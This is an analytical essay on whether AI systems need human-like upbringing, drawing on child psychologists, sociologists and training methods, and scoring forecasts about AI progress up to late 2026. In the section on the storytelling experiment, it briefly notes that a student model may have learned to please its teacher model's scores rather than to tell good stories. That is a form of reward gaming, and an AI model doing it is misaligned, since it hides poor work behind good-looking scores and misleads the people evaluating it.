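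For the third phase, Forethought assumes that AI researchers have invented a way of learning as efficient as a person's. A thousand people in each occupation could then record their work for four months, which would provide more than 300 years of experience per occupation. The main doubt is whether a learning method developed on computer tasks would work elsewhere. Forethought answers that learning methods transfer well even though trained networks don't. For example, a network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's training method works for both games. Similarly, humans evolved their way of learning as hunters and can now use it to learn string theory.

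The human example is better than chess and Go, which allow unlimited practice with perfect feedback, as most jobs don't. But it shows only that such a method is possible, not that AI systems will find one soon. The forecast also depends on the first phase, and Forethought itself expects that a lack of data could seriously delay that phase.

AI research may still be the job where the new employee's problem is easiest to solve. An AI company can observe its own staff, see where its models go wrong, and retrain them without asking anyone's permission. Other firms often buy AI services on the promise that the supplier will never train on their data, because their staff's knowledge helps keep competitors out. Forethought expects many of these firms to accept private versions that learn only for them. Even then, if only one person in the firm does a particular job, the model would have to learn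 by following that person around, as an apprentice does.

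## Upbringing by other people

According to the social premise, all of childhood depends on the kind of help an apprentice gets from someone who shows her the work and corrects her mistakes, and a machine would need such help too. But the writers who support some version of this premise disagree about what other people give a child.

### What a child gets from others

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who died in 1934, thought other people contribute to a child's development mainly by helping with tasks the child can't yet do alone. In *The Problem of Teaching and Mental Development at School Age* (translated 2017), he imagines two children who both perform like seven-year-olds when they work alone. With leading questions and demonstrations, one can solve problems meant for nine-year-olds, while the other can solve only those meant for children of seven and a half. Vygotsky called the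 range between what a child can do alone and what she can do with help the zone of proximate development, better known in English as the zone of proximal development. He thought a child would soon be able to do alone what she can now do with help, so teachers should aim at tasks slightly out of her reach.

He also thought that every higher mental ability appears twice, first between people and then inside the child. For example, children have to justify themselves in arguments with each other before they learn to check their own thoughts. Some abilities would therefore never develop without teaching. He contrasted such teaching with teaching an adult to type, which adds a skill but leaves the mind much as it was.

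His evidence for this stronger claim is thin. His analogy for teaching is a child with deaf parents who never hears speech and so never learns to speak. This case shows that a child has to encounter a language, but not that anyone has to teach it to her. The difference matters for a machine that encounters language only in writing.

Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who compares children with apes, puts more weight on understanding what other people are trying to do. *Cultural Learning Redux* (Tomasello, 2016) reviews experiments in which 18-month-olds watched an adult try to do something and fail. The children often did what the adult had meant to do. In another experiment, 14-month-olds saw an adult switch on a light with her head. They tended to copy this if her hands had been free, but used their own hands if hers had been busy.

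Children also learn norms and enforce them. If they have learned that people play a game differently at two tables, they object when a puppet follows the wrong table's rules. Unlike apes, they even copy steps that are obviously useless, apparently because they want to be like the people around them. And when an adult tells a child that chestnuts grow on a certain kind of tree, the child takes it as a fact about chestnuts in general. This trust has a drawback, since children shown one use for a new object tend to ignore its other uses.

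Tomasello adds that children learn by working together. They understand when they and a partner share a goal and are attending to the same thing, and they can swap roles. Two schoolchildren sometimes solve a problem that neither could solve alone, especially if they agree on what the problem is but disagree about the answer.

Alison Gopnik argues that the most important thing carers give a child is time. Fathers, grandmothers and unrelated helpers all feed and protect human children, on a scale no other ape matches, so a child can spend years exploring before she has to be good at anything. Chicks, at the other extreme, are competent at a few things almost from hatching and grow up fast. Gopnik stresses that young children work out a good deal of everyday physics, biology and psychology before they start school, with no explicit teaching, though she acknowledges that they also learn a lot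 by watching and listening to others.

### Claims that a machine needs a society

Unlike these psychologists, the sociologist Harry Collins was making a forecast about machines. His *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018), quoted on the website Conversational Leadership, claims that a computer must become a full part of ordinary human society before it can master a human language, pass a demanding Turing test and fully match human intelligence. It also claims that gradual improvement of existing techniques will never embed a computer in society that way.

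Collins uses "embedding" to mean taking part in a society. Processing data about the society isn't enough, as Baum (2020) explains in *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the book. Collins thinks that intelligence belongs to groups and that a brain mostly draws on what its group knows. Someone who grows up where nobody plays cricket has no concept of a cricket bat to compare with what she sees.

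In an interview with Justin Richards, Collins suggested a test that readers could try on their phones, which was to translate "The trophy would not fit into the suitcase because it was too small" into French. The French word for "it" is feminine if it refers to the suitcase and masculine if it refers to the trophy. Google Translate used the masculine form, although a person knows immediately that the suitcase was too small.

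Language models now handle sentences like this routinely, although nobody has embedded them in society in Collins's sense. So text can supply at least the ordinary knowledge of the world that this test requires.

Collins's own research suggests why. He spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves, without doing their physics, and twice passed as one of them when experts questioned him. He concluded that immersion in a group's language can largely replace taking part in its practical work. If conversation can do that, reading might do much of it too. Collins thinks spoken conversation is essential, but his success can't show that reading would have failed.

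Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, accepts that language models come closer to human socialisation than any earlier AI did. He now says they lack its first stage, in which a few trusted people at home call the same thing by the same name every time. If a parent called an object a rattle one day and a dog the next, the child would learn neither the word nor the idea that some statements are true. A model instead starts with the internet, which exposes it to every opinion at once, and developers try to add a moral upbringing afterwards, as "surrogate parents". Collins thinks a newborn who could miraculously read, but had only the internet, would form no stable picture of the world either.

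As evidence, he says he asked ChatGPT who he was. It listed six books as his. One didn't exist, two were altered versions of other people's titles, and another had the wrong title and date.

This is a poor example of his argument. Nobody on the internet disputes which books Collins wrote, so conflicting opinions can't explain the mistakes. More likely, the model was trained on too little text about him and guessed. Written language also has much of the consistency he thinks a baby needs, since nearly everyone who writes about dogs calls them dogs. His explanation fits better where people disagree, such as on morals and politics.

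François Chollet, who later created the ARC benchmarks, made a broader claim in a 2017 essay that argued against an intelligence explosion, in which an AI slightly better than people would design a better one, and so on. His own summary, which Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, was that human intelligence is largely held outside the brain, in civilisation. Feral children were part of his evidence. He wrote that children who grow up outside human culture develop no human intelligence, and that those raised in the wild from their earliest years can't acquire language when they return.

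He acknowledged that the evidence is scarce. It is also hard to interpret, because children in these cases have usually suffered severe neglect, and some may have had a disability before they were abandoned.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), accepted the facts for the sake of argument but disputed the inference drawn from them. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) points out that the human visual cortex doesn't develop well without visual input. This doesn't mean that all the information the cortex uses to process vision comes from outside. In an environment that always contains light, there is no selection pressure for a brain that can manage without it. Human babies have always had people around them, so human brains could evolve to depend on that too. A child's need for company therefore shows how human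 brains develop, but it doesn't settle what an engineer could build.

Yudkowsky's main example was Go. Human masters grow up playing against stronger players and studying old games. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned from a database of human games, and its successor AlphaGo Zero surpassed it after three days of playing only itself. Yudkowsky asked why general problem-solving ability couldn't also come from a database or from self-play.

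His reply succeeds as a rebuttal, but Go is an unusually easy case. AlphaGo Zero learned without human examples, but people had already invented the game and decided what counts as winning. Developers of language models have since relied heavily on the database option, training their models on the written record of the civilisation that Chollet thought so important.

### What the models got instead

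For nearly everything these writers think people supply, language models received a substitute:

| What people supply | Who stresses it | What language models received |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulated knowledge | Chollet | Human writing, during pretraining |
| Examples | Tomasello | Human writing, and demonstrations by paid experts |
| Correction | Vygotsky | Ratings of their answers, marking schemes and automatic checks |
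| Goals | Tomasello | Rewards chosen by developers, and users' instructions |
| Norms | Tomasello, Collins | Text about how people behave, and human judgements of good and harmful answers |
| Tasks of the right difficulty | Vygotsky | Expert-written tasks that the model can already solve some of the time |
| Protection while learning | Gopnik | A developer's money, and practice in which most failures do no harm |

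Most of the substitutes involve a lot of human work. To teach ChatGPT which text was unacceptable, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of snippets to a firm in Kenya, where workers labelled them, according to a *TIME* report that Collins cites. The labels drew on the workers' own upbringing. Collins observes that this worked because Kenyan workers and Western users share many basic moral judgements, which they all learned early in life.

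As models improved, developers needed people who knew more. In his essay on the data gap, Dwarkesh Patel recommends reading the job advertisements of Mercor and Surge, which supply training data. The companies look for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic reviews of company mergers, and consultants to produce market research. According to Patel, developers hire hundreds of experts for each skill, who also explain how they reached their answers and write marking schemes. A marking scheme lets a program grade work that has no single right answer, for example by checking whether a merger review mentions the target company's debts.

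Patel puts the revenue of this industry at billions of dollars a year and expects tens of billions soon. He gives no breakdown, but even the lower figure implies a great deal of teaching. Suppose one billion dollars goes to experts at $100 an hour:

$1,000,000,000 ÷ $100 = 10 million hours a year

Chiang thought that making a person takes several hundred thousand hours of effort. At 300,000 hours each, 10 million hours would be enough for about 33 people. That total is also more than the six million hours that Turing's sixty programmers would have needed to write an intelligent program by hand. The hourly rate is a guess, and the teaching was split among several companies' models, but developers have clearly relied on human help.

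They also have to pitch tasks at the right level, for a reason that Vygotsky would have recognised. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same task many times, and a training program makes the better-than-average attempts more likely. If every attempt fails, none is better than average and the model learns nothing. For a model that succeeds with probability p on each of n attempts:

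chance that every attempt fails = (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that solves a task once in 100 tries will almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. If it solves the task once in 10,000 tries, all 1,000 attempts will fail about 90% of the time. The model learns nothing when every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, so the useful tasks are those it can sometimes do, much like the ones in a child's zone of proximal development. When a task is too hard, developers can train the model on expert demonstrations until it starts to succeed occasionally, which is one reason they need so many demonstrations.

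The self-distillation method for lasting learning is even closer to Vygotsky's description. One copy of the model, with helpful material in its context, trains a second copy that lacks the material, until the second can do alone what the first could do with help.

One difference is how far teaching carries over to other skills. Vygotsky discusses experiments by the American psychologist Edward Thorndike and others, in which practice at one skill hardly improved similar ones. For instance, adults who had learned to judge the length of short lines couldn't do it with long ones. Thorndike concluded that teaching builds many separate abilities. Vygotsky disagreed, at least about children, because he thought learning to write or do arithmetic starts a wider development. Patel thinks models learn the way Thorndike described, and compares the result to Frankenstein's monster, sewn together from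 a billion examples. GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games shows that some of its training does carry over. Still, if training carried over as well as a good education does, developers would have less reason to hire hundreds of lawyers to teach models one kind of document.

### Experiments with an artificial teacher

Researchers can't ethically raise a child without company, but they can vary how much social feedback a small language model gets. Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Once Upon a Time*, did this with storytelling. Their student model had the design of GPT-2 and trained on text from the BabyLM competition. The interactive stage worked like this:

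1. The student receives the opening of a fairy tale, the same one every time, and continues it.
2. A larger model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, gives the story up to three points each for readability, coherence and creativity.
3. A training program adjusts the student's weights to earn more reward. About 71% of the reward comes from these points and 29% from the length of the story, with a penalty if the student drifts too far from what it learned in pretraining.

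The student model generated 331,200 stories, which the researchers count as 1 million words of input. A model trained on 90 million words before this stage scored 2.3 out of 9 afterwards, beating a model trained on 500 million words without feedback. For this task, 1 million words of interaction improved the score at least as much as 410 million extra words of text.

This seems to explain much of why children need so little language. But the teacher model, Llama, scored the stories in both training and the test, so the student may have learned what Llama scores highly as much as how to tell a good story. Nobody checked the scores against human ratings, and 2.3 out of 9 is still a poor score. The method reduced the words of input but not the computing time, since the interactive stage took more than twice as much of it as training on 900 million words.

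Turing's point about rewards also limits what the student can have learned. The teacher's total has ten possible values, so it carries at most 3.3 bits of information:

331,200 stories × 3.3 bits ≈ 1.1 million bits ≈ 137 kilobytes

That is about the size of a 25,000-word plain text file. The feedback can't have taught the student much English, so it must mostly have changed how the student used the English it already had. The results fit this, since a student that had read only 20 million words scored close to zero throughout. Mayer Martins and colleagues estimate that a model needs to read somewhere between 20 and 50 million words before feedback helps.

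Feedback also had little effect on other skills. Most BabyLM test scores hardly changed for a student model trained on 900 million words. Its score for keeping track of objects rose from 30.3% to 33.1%, which might reflect practice at following characters through a story, but other BabyLM results showed that scores on that test are erratic. Its average on a group of tasks that require extra training fell by 0.7 points.

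The organisers of BabyLM's interaction class tried another kind of feedback in their baseline, rewarding the student model when its continuation of a story resembled the teacher's. Mayer Martins and colleagues found that this model did slightly worse than a text-only one at grammar and at keeping track of objects. The competition's overall results also suggest that small models have so far gained little general language ability from interaction.

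These experiments are weak evidence about children because the interaction was so limited. When a toddler points at a dog and says "cow", her father looks where she is pointing, works out what she meant, and answers with the right word. Llama replied to the student with a score out of nine, never with a sentence, and the two models had nothing to look at together. An experiment closer to Tomasello's theory would give both models a shared scene and a joint task, and let the teacher adjust its help to what the student had misunderstood.

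### Whether anyone raised the models

This history can be read as a failure of the social premise. Nobody looked after the models, shared a meal with them or taught them at home, yet they learned to write, program and reason about unfamiliar games. This is strong evidence against the view that these abilities require a live relationship with particular people, which Collins held about fluent language in 2018. Baum had suspected that such a relationship was unnecessary. In a survey he helped run about a decade before his review, most specialists in general AI said that an AI could manage with text or voice alone, without a real or virtual robot body.

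On the other reading, the premise held, because models absorbed human teaching in another form. Gopnik defends a version of this with the folk tale of stone soup, in which travellers say they can make soup from stones and villagers gradually add carrots, onions and a chicken. In a talk reported by the John Templeton Foundation, she compared the stones to the models and the vegetables to everything people contribute, including their writing, labels and ratings. She has long called the models "cultural technologies", like print and libraries (quoted in Willison, 2025).

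Nothing could count against this reading if any human contribution qualifies as teaching, because people build every machine. It becomes testable if it predicts that a machine will do worse as people contribute less. That prediction failed for Go, where AlphaGo Zero did better without human games. The prediction also did badly in Minecraft, where one program learned to find diamonds without human examples. In mathematics and programming, where progress has been fastest, automatic checkers have taken over much of the correction from people. But the models that improved so quickly in those areas had all begun by training on human writing. There is no comparable case of a machine gaining general ability, as opposed to skill at one game, without starting from human writing.

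Gopnik's account therefore describes the history better, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that general AI will be slow to arrive, because developers can have many people teach a model at once and then copy the finished model. Dependence on other people would slow a machine down only where teaching requires a long relationship with one pupil, as teaching a firm's unwritten habits might.

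Gopnik is less convincing about what large models can do. In the same talk, she said that four-year-olds are very good at thinking of something new and that large models are "terrible" at it. Asked what would change her mind, she described a system that explores the external world by itself and revises its beliefs in response. Astra does this in the ARC games, though on a small grid rather than in the external world, and its success there is hard to reconcile with Gopnik's "terrible".

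### Growing up without human text

Astra trained on an enormous amount of human text before it explored anything, so its success can't show whether an agent could acquire goals, norms and judgement without inheriting them from human writing. Testing that would require putting agents in a rich world with no human text or recordings, and no reward for any particular human task, then observing what goals they developed and how they treated each other.

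Existing experiments cover only parts of this. Self-play programs become highly skilled without human examples, but their designers choose the goal. According to work that Mayer Martins and colleagues cite, artificial agents that have to cooperate in signalling games can invent their own codes. But a code for a simple game is far from a language for discussing whether an action was fair.

Children can make up norms as well as inherit them. Tomasello describes groups of three preschoolers who had a complicated game apparatus and knew only its general goal. When they ran into obstacles, they often invented rules and then taught newcomers that one had to play this way. But these children had already spent several years among people who make rules.

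Yudkowsky points out that humanity as a whole learned without teachers, and he calls this a kind of self-play. A population of agents could therefore probably develop norms without teachers too. But people took a great many generations to do it, and they started with social instincts shaped by evolution. Nobody knows how much of that history a simulation would have to repeat, or which instincts a designer would have to put in.

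The outcome would also be hard to judge. Agents that grew up apart from people might cooperate well by rules that we would find strange or repellent. Chiang told Crockett that nobody knows how to build a machine that can imagine another person's feelings. He adds that even in humans, a good upbringing doesn't guarantee good behaviour. His example is the executives of ExxonMobil, whose parents almost certainly taught them to treat others as they would like to be treated.

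Companies have little reason to pay for such an experiment. Human writing is their cheapest training material, and a model trained without it would be useless to customers until it learned to communicate with them.

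## What sceptics and forecasters predicted, and what happened

Several people have turned comparisons with human development into testable predictions. Some are about abilities, such as whether a robot can tie a shoelace by a certain year. Others are about mechanisms, such as whether a machine must learn from as few examples as a child does to do a job. Many of the predicted dates are still years away, so for now one can only check how well the reasoning behind those predictions has held up.

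### Four children

In July 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks set AI researchers four goals in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now*. A machine should be able to:

- recognise objects as well as a two-year-old
- follow and use speech as well as a four-year-old
- work with its hands as well as a six-year-old
- understand other people as well as an eight-year-old

Brooks thought AI was far from meeting any of the four goals. He gave no dates, and he didn't want anyone to turn the goals into tests. A system would meet a goal if well-informed people, after spending a lot of time with it and with children of that age, judged it as competent as the children. He considered all four goals crucial for general AI, but only a small part of what it would take.

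The two-year-old Brooks describes knows a chair by what it is for, even if it looks unlike any chair she has seen, and can pick out a rock to sit on. After seeing one drawing or toy of a giraffe, she can recognise giraffes for the rest of her life. During a talk, Brooks once called a two-year-old up on stage and showed her a key she had never seen, and she told him, a little scornfully, that it was a key.

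Current models can name an odd-looking chair in a photograph and suggest which rock would make a good seat. They can also use a new category after seeing one example in a session. But a child who learns what a giraffe is from one example is supposed to remember it for life, whereas a model with fixed weights does not retain the new category after the session ends.

### Picture puzzles for children

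BabyVision is the closest thing to a test of Brooks's first goal. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) based its 388 picture puzzles on children's textbooks and tests of visual development, and the puzzles require little language or general knowledge. In one puzzle, tangled lines connect a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins, and the solver has to say which item goes in which bin. Others involve counting stacked blocks or spotting the one picture that differs from the rest.

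Sixteen adults scored 94.1% on average. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, while GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. The adults counted the blocks perfectly, but no model got more than 20.5% of those puzzles right. In the puzzle with the bins, Gemini switched from one line to another where the two crossed. Chen and colleagues think the models make such mistakes because they turn the picture into words, which can't capture the exact course of a curve.

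Twenty children at each of four ages took a version with only 20 questions. Gemini did better than the three-year-olds but was about 20 points behind the six-year-olds. Most of the other models did worse than the three-year-olds.

By July 2026, the scores were much higher. The model card for *Kimi K3*, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, lists 90.5% for Claude Fable 5, 88.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 85.7% for Kimi K3. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81.2%, only a few versions after the model that scored 14.2%. Fable 5 was 3.6 points, or about 14 puzzles, behind the adults.

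However, the newer models could write and run Python programs to enlarge part of a picture or follow a line pixel by pixel. Moonshot gives no BabyVision scores without Python. On four other vision tests where it gives scores both with and without Python, Python added between about 2 and 23 points. Even if Python added 23 points on BabyVision, Fable 5 would have scored about 67% without it, well above January's best. But Python may help more on BabyVision than on those tests, and because the puzzles are public, developers may have trained on them or on similar ones.

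The finding that the best models do worse than a six-year-old on visual tasks was therefore out of date within about six months, at least for models that can write programs. Nobody yet knows whether these models do better than a six-year-old, because the children took only the short version of the test.

### Conversation, other people's beliefs, and hands

The four-year-old Brooks describes follows long conversations, finishes other people's half-sentences in her head, and enjoys nonsense. Language models can handle all of this in writing. She also knows from a glance which of three people a remark is meant for, and notices when someone she knows sounds odd. Models' success with text doesn't show that they could do these things in a noisy room.

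Brooks used the false-belief task to illustrate the social understanding of an eight-year-old. A child watches someone see a toy elephant in Box A and leave the room. An experimenter then moves the elephant to Box B and asks the child where the person will look for it. Older children say Box A, because they understand that the person now believes something false. A language model can answer the written question, but psychologists have published many versions of it, so the answer could come from the training data. Brooks also meant broader social skills, such as noticing that a stranger is lost and pointing the way. By his own standard, only people who had spent a long time with the system could judge it, and their verdict could depend heavily on who they were.

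Dexterity is easier to judge, and Brooks is still right about it. The six-year-old he describes ties her shoelaces, eats with chopsticks, gets dressed and can safely pick up a cat. No robot can do such things in a new place with unfamiliar objects, as he wanted.

Brooks has also made dated predictions about robots, mostly in the form "no earlier than". In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he predicted that the dexterity of robots in real use would remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. He pointed out that companies' videos mostly show slow pinching grips, and that a person controls the robot remotely in live demonstrations. No company had shown a robot handling several small objects at once in one hand, as people do when sorting coins.

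In July 2026, Brooks marked two of his 2018 predictions about robots as correct in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, about 18 months before their deadline. One was that no robot would physically help elderly people with several tasks, such as getting out of bed and using the toilet, before 2028. He knew of no reliable demonstration of a robot helping with even one of these tasks.

Brooks is assessing his own predictions, and he runs a robotics company that competes for attention with the ones he criticises. Still, his conclusion about robot hands fits the other evidence. People can do useful work by controlling a robot's hands remotely, but programs trained on millions of hours of demonstrations can't do it in general.

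He grades himself more generously on language models. In 2018, he predicted that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts language models as that. But language models are deep learning, as his own account of how they work shows, so he was right only about the timing of a big advance.

### A decade of agents

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's self-driving work, said on Patel's podcast in October 2025 that this would be the decade of agents, rather than the year of agents, as some in the industry had been saying. He thought of an agent as something like an employee or an intern, and said nobody would hire one yet because agents weren't intelligent enough, couldn't use computers well, couldn't handle enough kinds of input besides text, and didn't remember what people told them. Based on his experience with similar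 problems, he guessed that fixing all this would take about ten years.

Karpathy's forecast runs to about 2035, but some of the obstacles have shrunk quickly. Moonshot's table lists Claude Fable 5 at 85.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of using ordinary computer programs, though the model scores only 66.1% on the newer OSWorld 2.0. The BabyVision scores suggest similar progress with pictures. Lasting memory has improved much less, since agents that keep notes still reuse little of what they have learned. Karpathy didn't say what would count as finished, so people could easily disagree in 2035 about whether he was right.

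A few months earlier, Patel had given even odds to two forecasts. The first was that by 2028 an AI could do his small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing invoices by email, as well as a competent manager could in a week. The second was that by 2032 an AI could learn on the job as well as people do. Neither date has arrived, and a single miss would not prove him wrong, because someone who gives even odds expects to miss half the time.

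### Less than one in a thousand

Yarrow Bouchard made a much bolder forecast in November 2025. In *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, Bouchard put the chance of general AI before the end of 2032 well below 1 in 1,000. Later that month, Bouchard put the chance before the end of 2034 below 1 in 5,000.

The argument starts from AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program. Bouchard credits it with 60,000 years of practice and compares this with a deliberately exaggerated human career, in which a player practises 16 hours a day from birth to age 35:

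35 years × 16/24 ≈ 23 years of practice

60,000 ÷ 23 ≈ 2,600

People therefore learn the game more than 2,500 times faster. The figure of 60,000 years is probably too high, since DeepMind's published training figures imply about 13,000 years for the whole league of agents, which would reduce the ratio to about 560. But no professional has practised for close to 23 years without a break. Two years is more realistic and would raise the ratio to about 6,500, so the gap is real.

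Bouchard then argues that developers can't make up for this gap with more data and computation:

- By a calculation of the philosopher Toby Ord, scaling up reinforcement learning by as much again as developers already have would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year.
- Models can't learn from video the way they learn from text.
- For many skills there is hardly any data. Psychotherapy sessions, for example, are private, and even students training to be therapists rarely see recordings of them.
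- Most jobs keep changing, so a slow learner will always be behind.
- Models barely generalise beyond their training data. As evidence, Bouchard claims that no language model has ever produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field.

The last claim has failed, as AI systems have since proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. The claim about video looks weaker too, because Dreamer 4 learned about Minecraft mostly from recordings. The point about changing jobs has held up better. Although GPT-6 Astra adapts quickly to unfamiliar games, no system has shown that it can keep up with a real job for months the way an employee does. Ord's figure doesn't rule out progress by other means, and METR's time horizons have grown about fivefold since the essay.

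Even if all five arguments were sound, they wouldn't support such a low number. They are about scaling up existing methods, so general AI could still arrive by 2032 if somebody found a better one. On learning from video, Bouchard writes in a footnote that "we have no idea when it will be solved". If a method for efficient learning were equally likely to turn up in any of the next hundred years, the chance of finding it within seven would be 7%. If only one in ten such discoveries led to general AI in time, the chance of general AI by 2032 would still be 0.7%, seven times Bouchard's upper limit.

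Bouchard also has little to gain from being this confident. Compared with someone who gave even odds, Bouchard will have given the actual outcome about twice the probability if there is no general AI by the end of 2032, but less than a five-hundredth of the probability if there is.

### The same gap, opposite conclusions

Steven Byrnes agrees with Bouchard that people learn far more efficiently than machines and that nobody knows how to close the gap. But Bouchard concludes that general AI is far off, while Byrnes thinks it could come with little warning.

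Bouchard and Byrnes disagree about what happens after somebody finds the missing method. Bouchard sees no reason to expect that knowledge soon, and even less to expect it "suddenly, with no warning or lead up". If Byrnes is right that one gaming graphics card could be enough to train a human-level AI, a small group could quickly go from an unimpressive program to a very capable one, leaving little time to make it safe. The larger the gap between human and machine learning, the more existing hardware could do once the method was known.

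Progress so far can't show whether Bouchard or Byrnes is right. If machines stay inefficient learners for another five years, Bouchard will take it as a sign that the problem is hard, but Byrnes also expects efficiency to stay low until someone finds the method. Steady gains in efficiency from ordinary research would count against both, because general AI would then be closer than Bouchard thinks and people would have more warning than Byrnes fears.

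### Cotra's forecast and its main error

Cotra's 2020 report, which included the lifetime anchor, is the most detailed forecast that used human biology. Its median date for transformative AI was in the 2050s, and in 2022 she moved her own median to 2040. Nobody can score the 2020 forecast until the 2050s, but most forecasters now expect general AI before then.

According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, her biggest mistake had nothing to do with brains. She underestimated the growth of effective computation, which is the amount of computation used in training multiplied by the improvement in how well methods use it. The post draws on a review by John Crox, who checked a 2023 update of Cotra's model by Tom Davidson against Epoch AI's data:

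| | Expected growth per year | Observed growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of methods | about 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective computation | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

(The two figures of 3.6 are a coincidence. The 2.8 follows from dividing the expected total by 1.3, and the observed figures don't multiply exactly because of rounding.)

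Cotra had relied mainly on one study of how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019, the best method needed 44 times less computation, which meant efficiency had improved by a factor of about 1.7 a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, since researchers couldn't work on it directly and might have to solve several problems at once. She wrote that she had spent less time on this than on any other main part of the model.

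Using the study's figure unchanged would have raised her expected total only to about 4.7 times a year. The larger problem was the choice of task. Researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for matching AlexNet, an old target, while the most advanced models still had plenty of room for improvement.

Small differences in annual growth add up quickly. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes the distance Cotra's model had to cover as about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion:

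At 3.6 times a year: 12 ÷ log₁₀ 3.6 ≈ 22 years

At 10.7 times a year: 12 ÷ log₁₀ 10.7 ≈ 12 years

Counting from 2020, that is the difference between 2042 and 2032. Crox's full recalculation similarly moves Davidson's median from 2043 to 2030.

Some of Cotra's early critics had noticed the weak point. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that her complicated model depended on one or two inputs, and mentioned in passing that her estimate of how fast methods would improve rested on a single paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research guessed in 2022 that methods would improve faster than she assumed. He also criticised her for treating important inputs as fixed numbers when they were uncertain. Partly for that reason, her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecasts.

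### Whether the biological comparisons were sound

The retrospective defends the biological comparisons on the grounds that they hardly affected the result. Dropping all of Cotra's estimates except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the median, because the very high and very low estimates roughly cancel out.

One of Cotra's estimates was the computation performed by all animal brains during evolution, nearly all of which comes from nematodes, tiny worms that are extremely numerous. Critics think that if a method treats the number of worms as evidence about AI, its other estimates can't be trusted either. Averaging the estimates didn't satisfy them, because averaging reduces noise in measurements of the same thing but doesn't correct unsound reasoning behind all of them.

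Critics also dispute the claim that progress followed the path Cotra described. Eliezer Yudkowsky had objected in 2021 that some new approach would make her calculation irrelevant before the 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* counts him as right about the timing but says no such approach has appeared. The critics reply that reasoning models are such an approach. They estimate that GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before, and that much of the improvement came from letting the model think for longer. Others answer that long reasoning soon becomes more expensive than hiring a person, so it can't replace growth in training computation for long.

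The critics are right that Cotra's model left out an important source of progress. But her estimate of better methods could still be at fault, because correcting the growth figures alone moves the forecast more than a decade earlier.

The retrospective goes too far in the other direction when it treats the biological comparisons as roughly confirmed. Its evidence is that the corrected model gives 2030, as many forecasters now expect, but this is only one forecast agreeing with others. The real test of Cotra's comparisons is when general AI arrives, which nobody knows yet. If effective computation grows 10.7 times a year, general AI that arrived in 2035 instead of 2030 would have needed about 140,000 times as much of it.

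### Forecasters who don't use childhood

The AI Futures Project, a group known for short timelines, has also underestimated recent progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded to METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. They took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of this happening by November at less than 4%, even in the most aggressive version of their model.

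They now expect an AI in 2027 that could replace all of a company's human researchers, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. If that happens, Patel's and Karpathy's dates will have been far too late, and Bouchard's forecast will almost certainly have failed.

There are good reasons to be cautious about this forecast. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and Lifland and colleagues wrote quickly and warn of possible errors. Their simpler calculations for the AI researcher give dates as late as mid-2028. But this forecast will soon be easy to check, unlike most of the others.

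### The scorecard

| Who and when | Claim | About | Reasoning | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks, 2018 | AI lacks a two-year-old's object recognition | Ability | Children know objects by their use and learn from one example | Mostly overtaken, except for learning that lasts |
| Brooks, 2018 | AI lacks a four-year-old's language | Ability | Children use tone, gaze and context | Failed for writing; no clear result for group conversation |
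| Brooks, 2018 | AI lacks a six-year-old's dexterity | Ability | Children can handle unfamiliar objects | Held so far |
| Brooks, 2018 | AI lacks an eight-year-old's social understanding | Ability | Children reason about other people's beliefs | Too vague to score |
| Brooks, 2018 | No robot before 2050 has "any real idea" of people, as a six-year-old does | Ability | Slow progress in robotics | Not yet due, and too vague |
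| Collins, 2018 | A computer can't master language without joining human society | Mechanism | People learn language by taking part in a society | Failed for written language |
| Cotra, 2020 | Median for transformative AI in the 2050s | Ability | Computation in brains and neural networks | Not yet due; growth forecast failed |
| Patel, 2025 | Even odds of AI doing a business's taxes by 2028 | Ability | Long computer tasks give little training data | Not yet due |
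| Patel, 2025 | Even odds of human-like learning on the job by 2032 | Mechanism | Employees improve with practice | Not yet due |
| Karpathy, 2025 | Useful agents will take about a decade | Both | Agents lack what an employee has, including memory | Not yet due, and loosely defined |
| Bouchard, 2025 | Below 0.1% chance of general AI by the end of 2032 | Both | People learn thousands of times faster | Not yet due |
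| Bouchard, 2025 | No language model has had a correct, novel idea | Ability | Models barely generalise | Failed |

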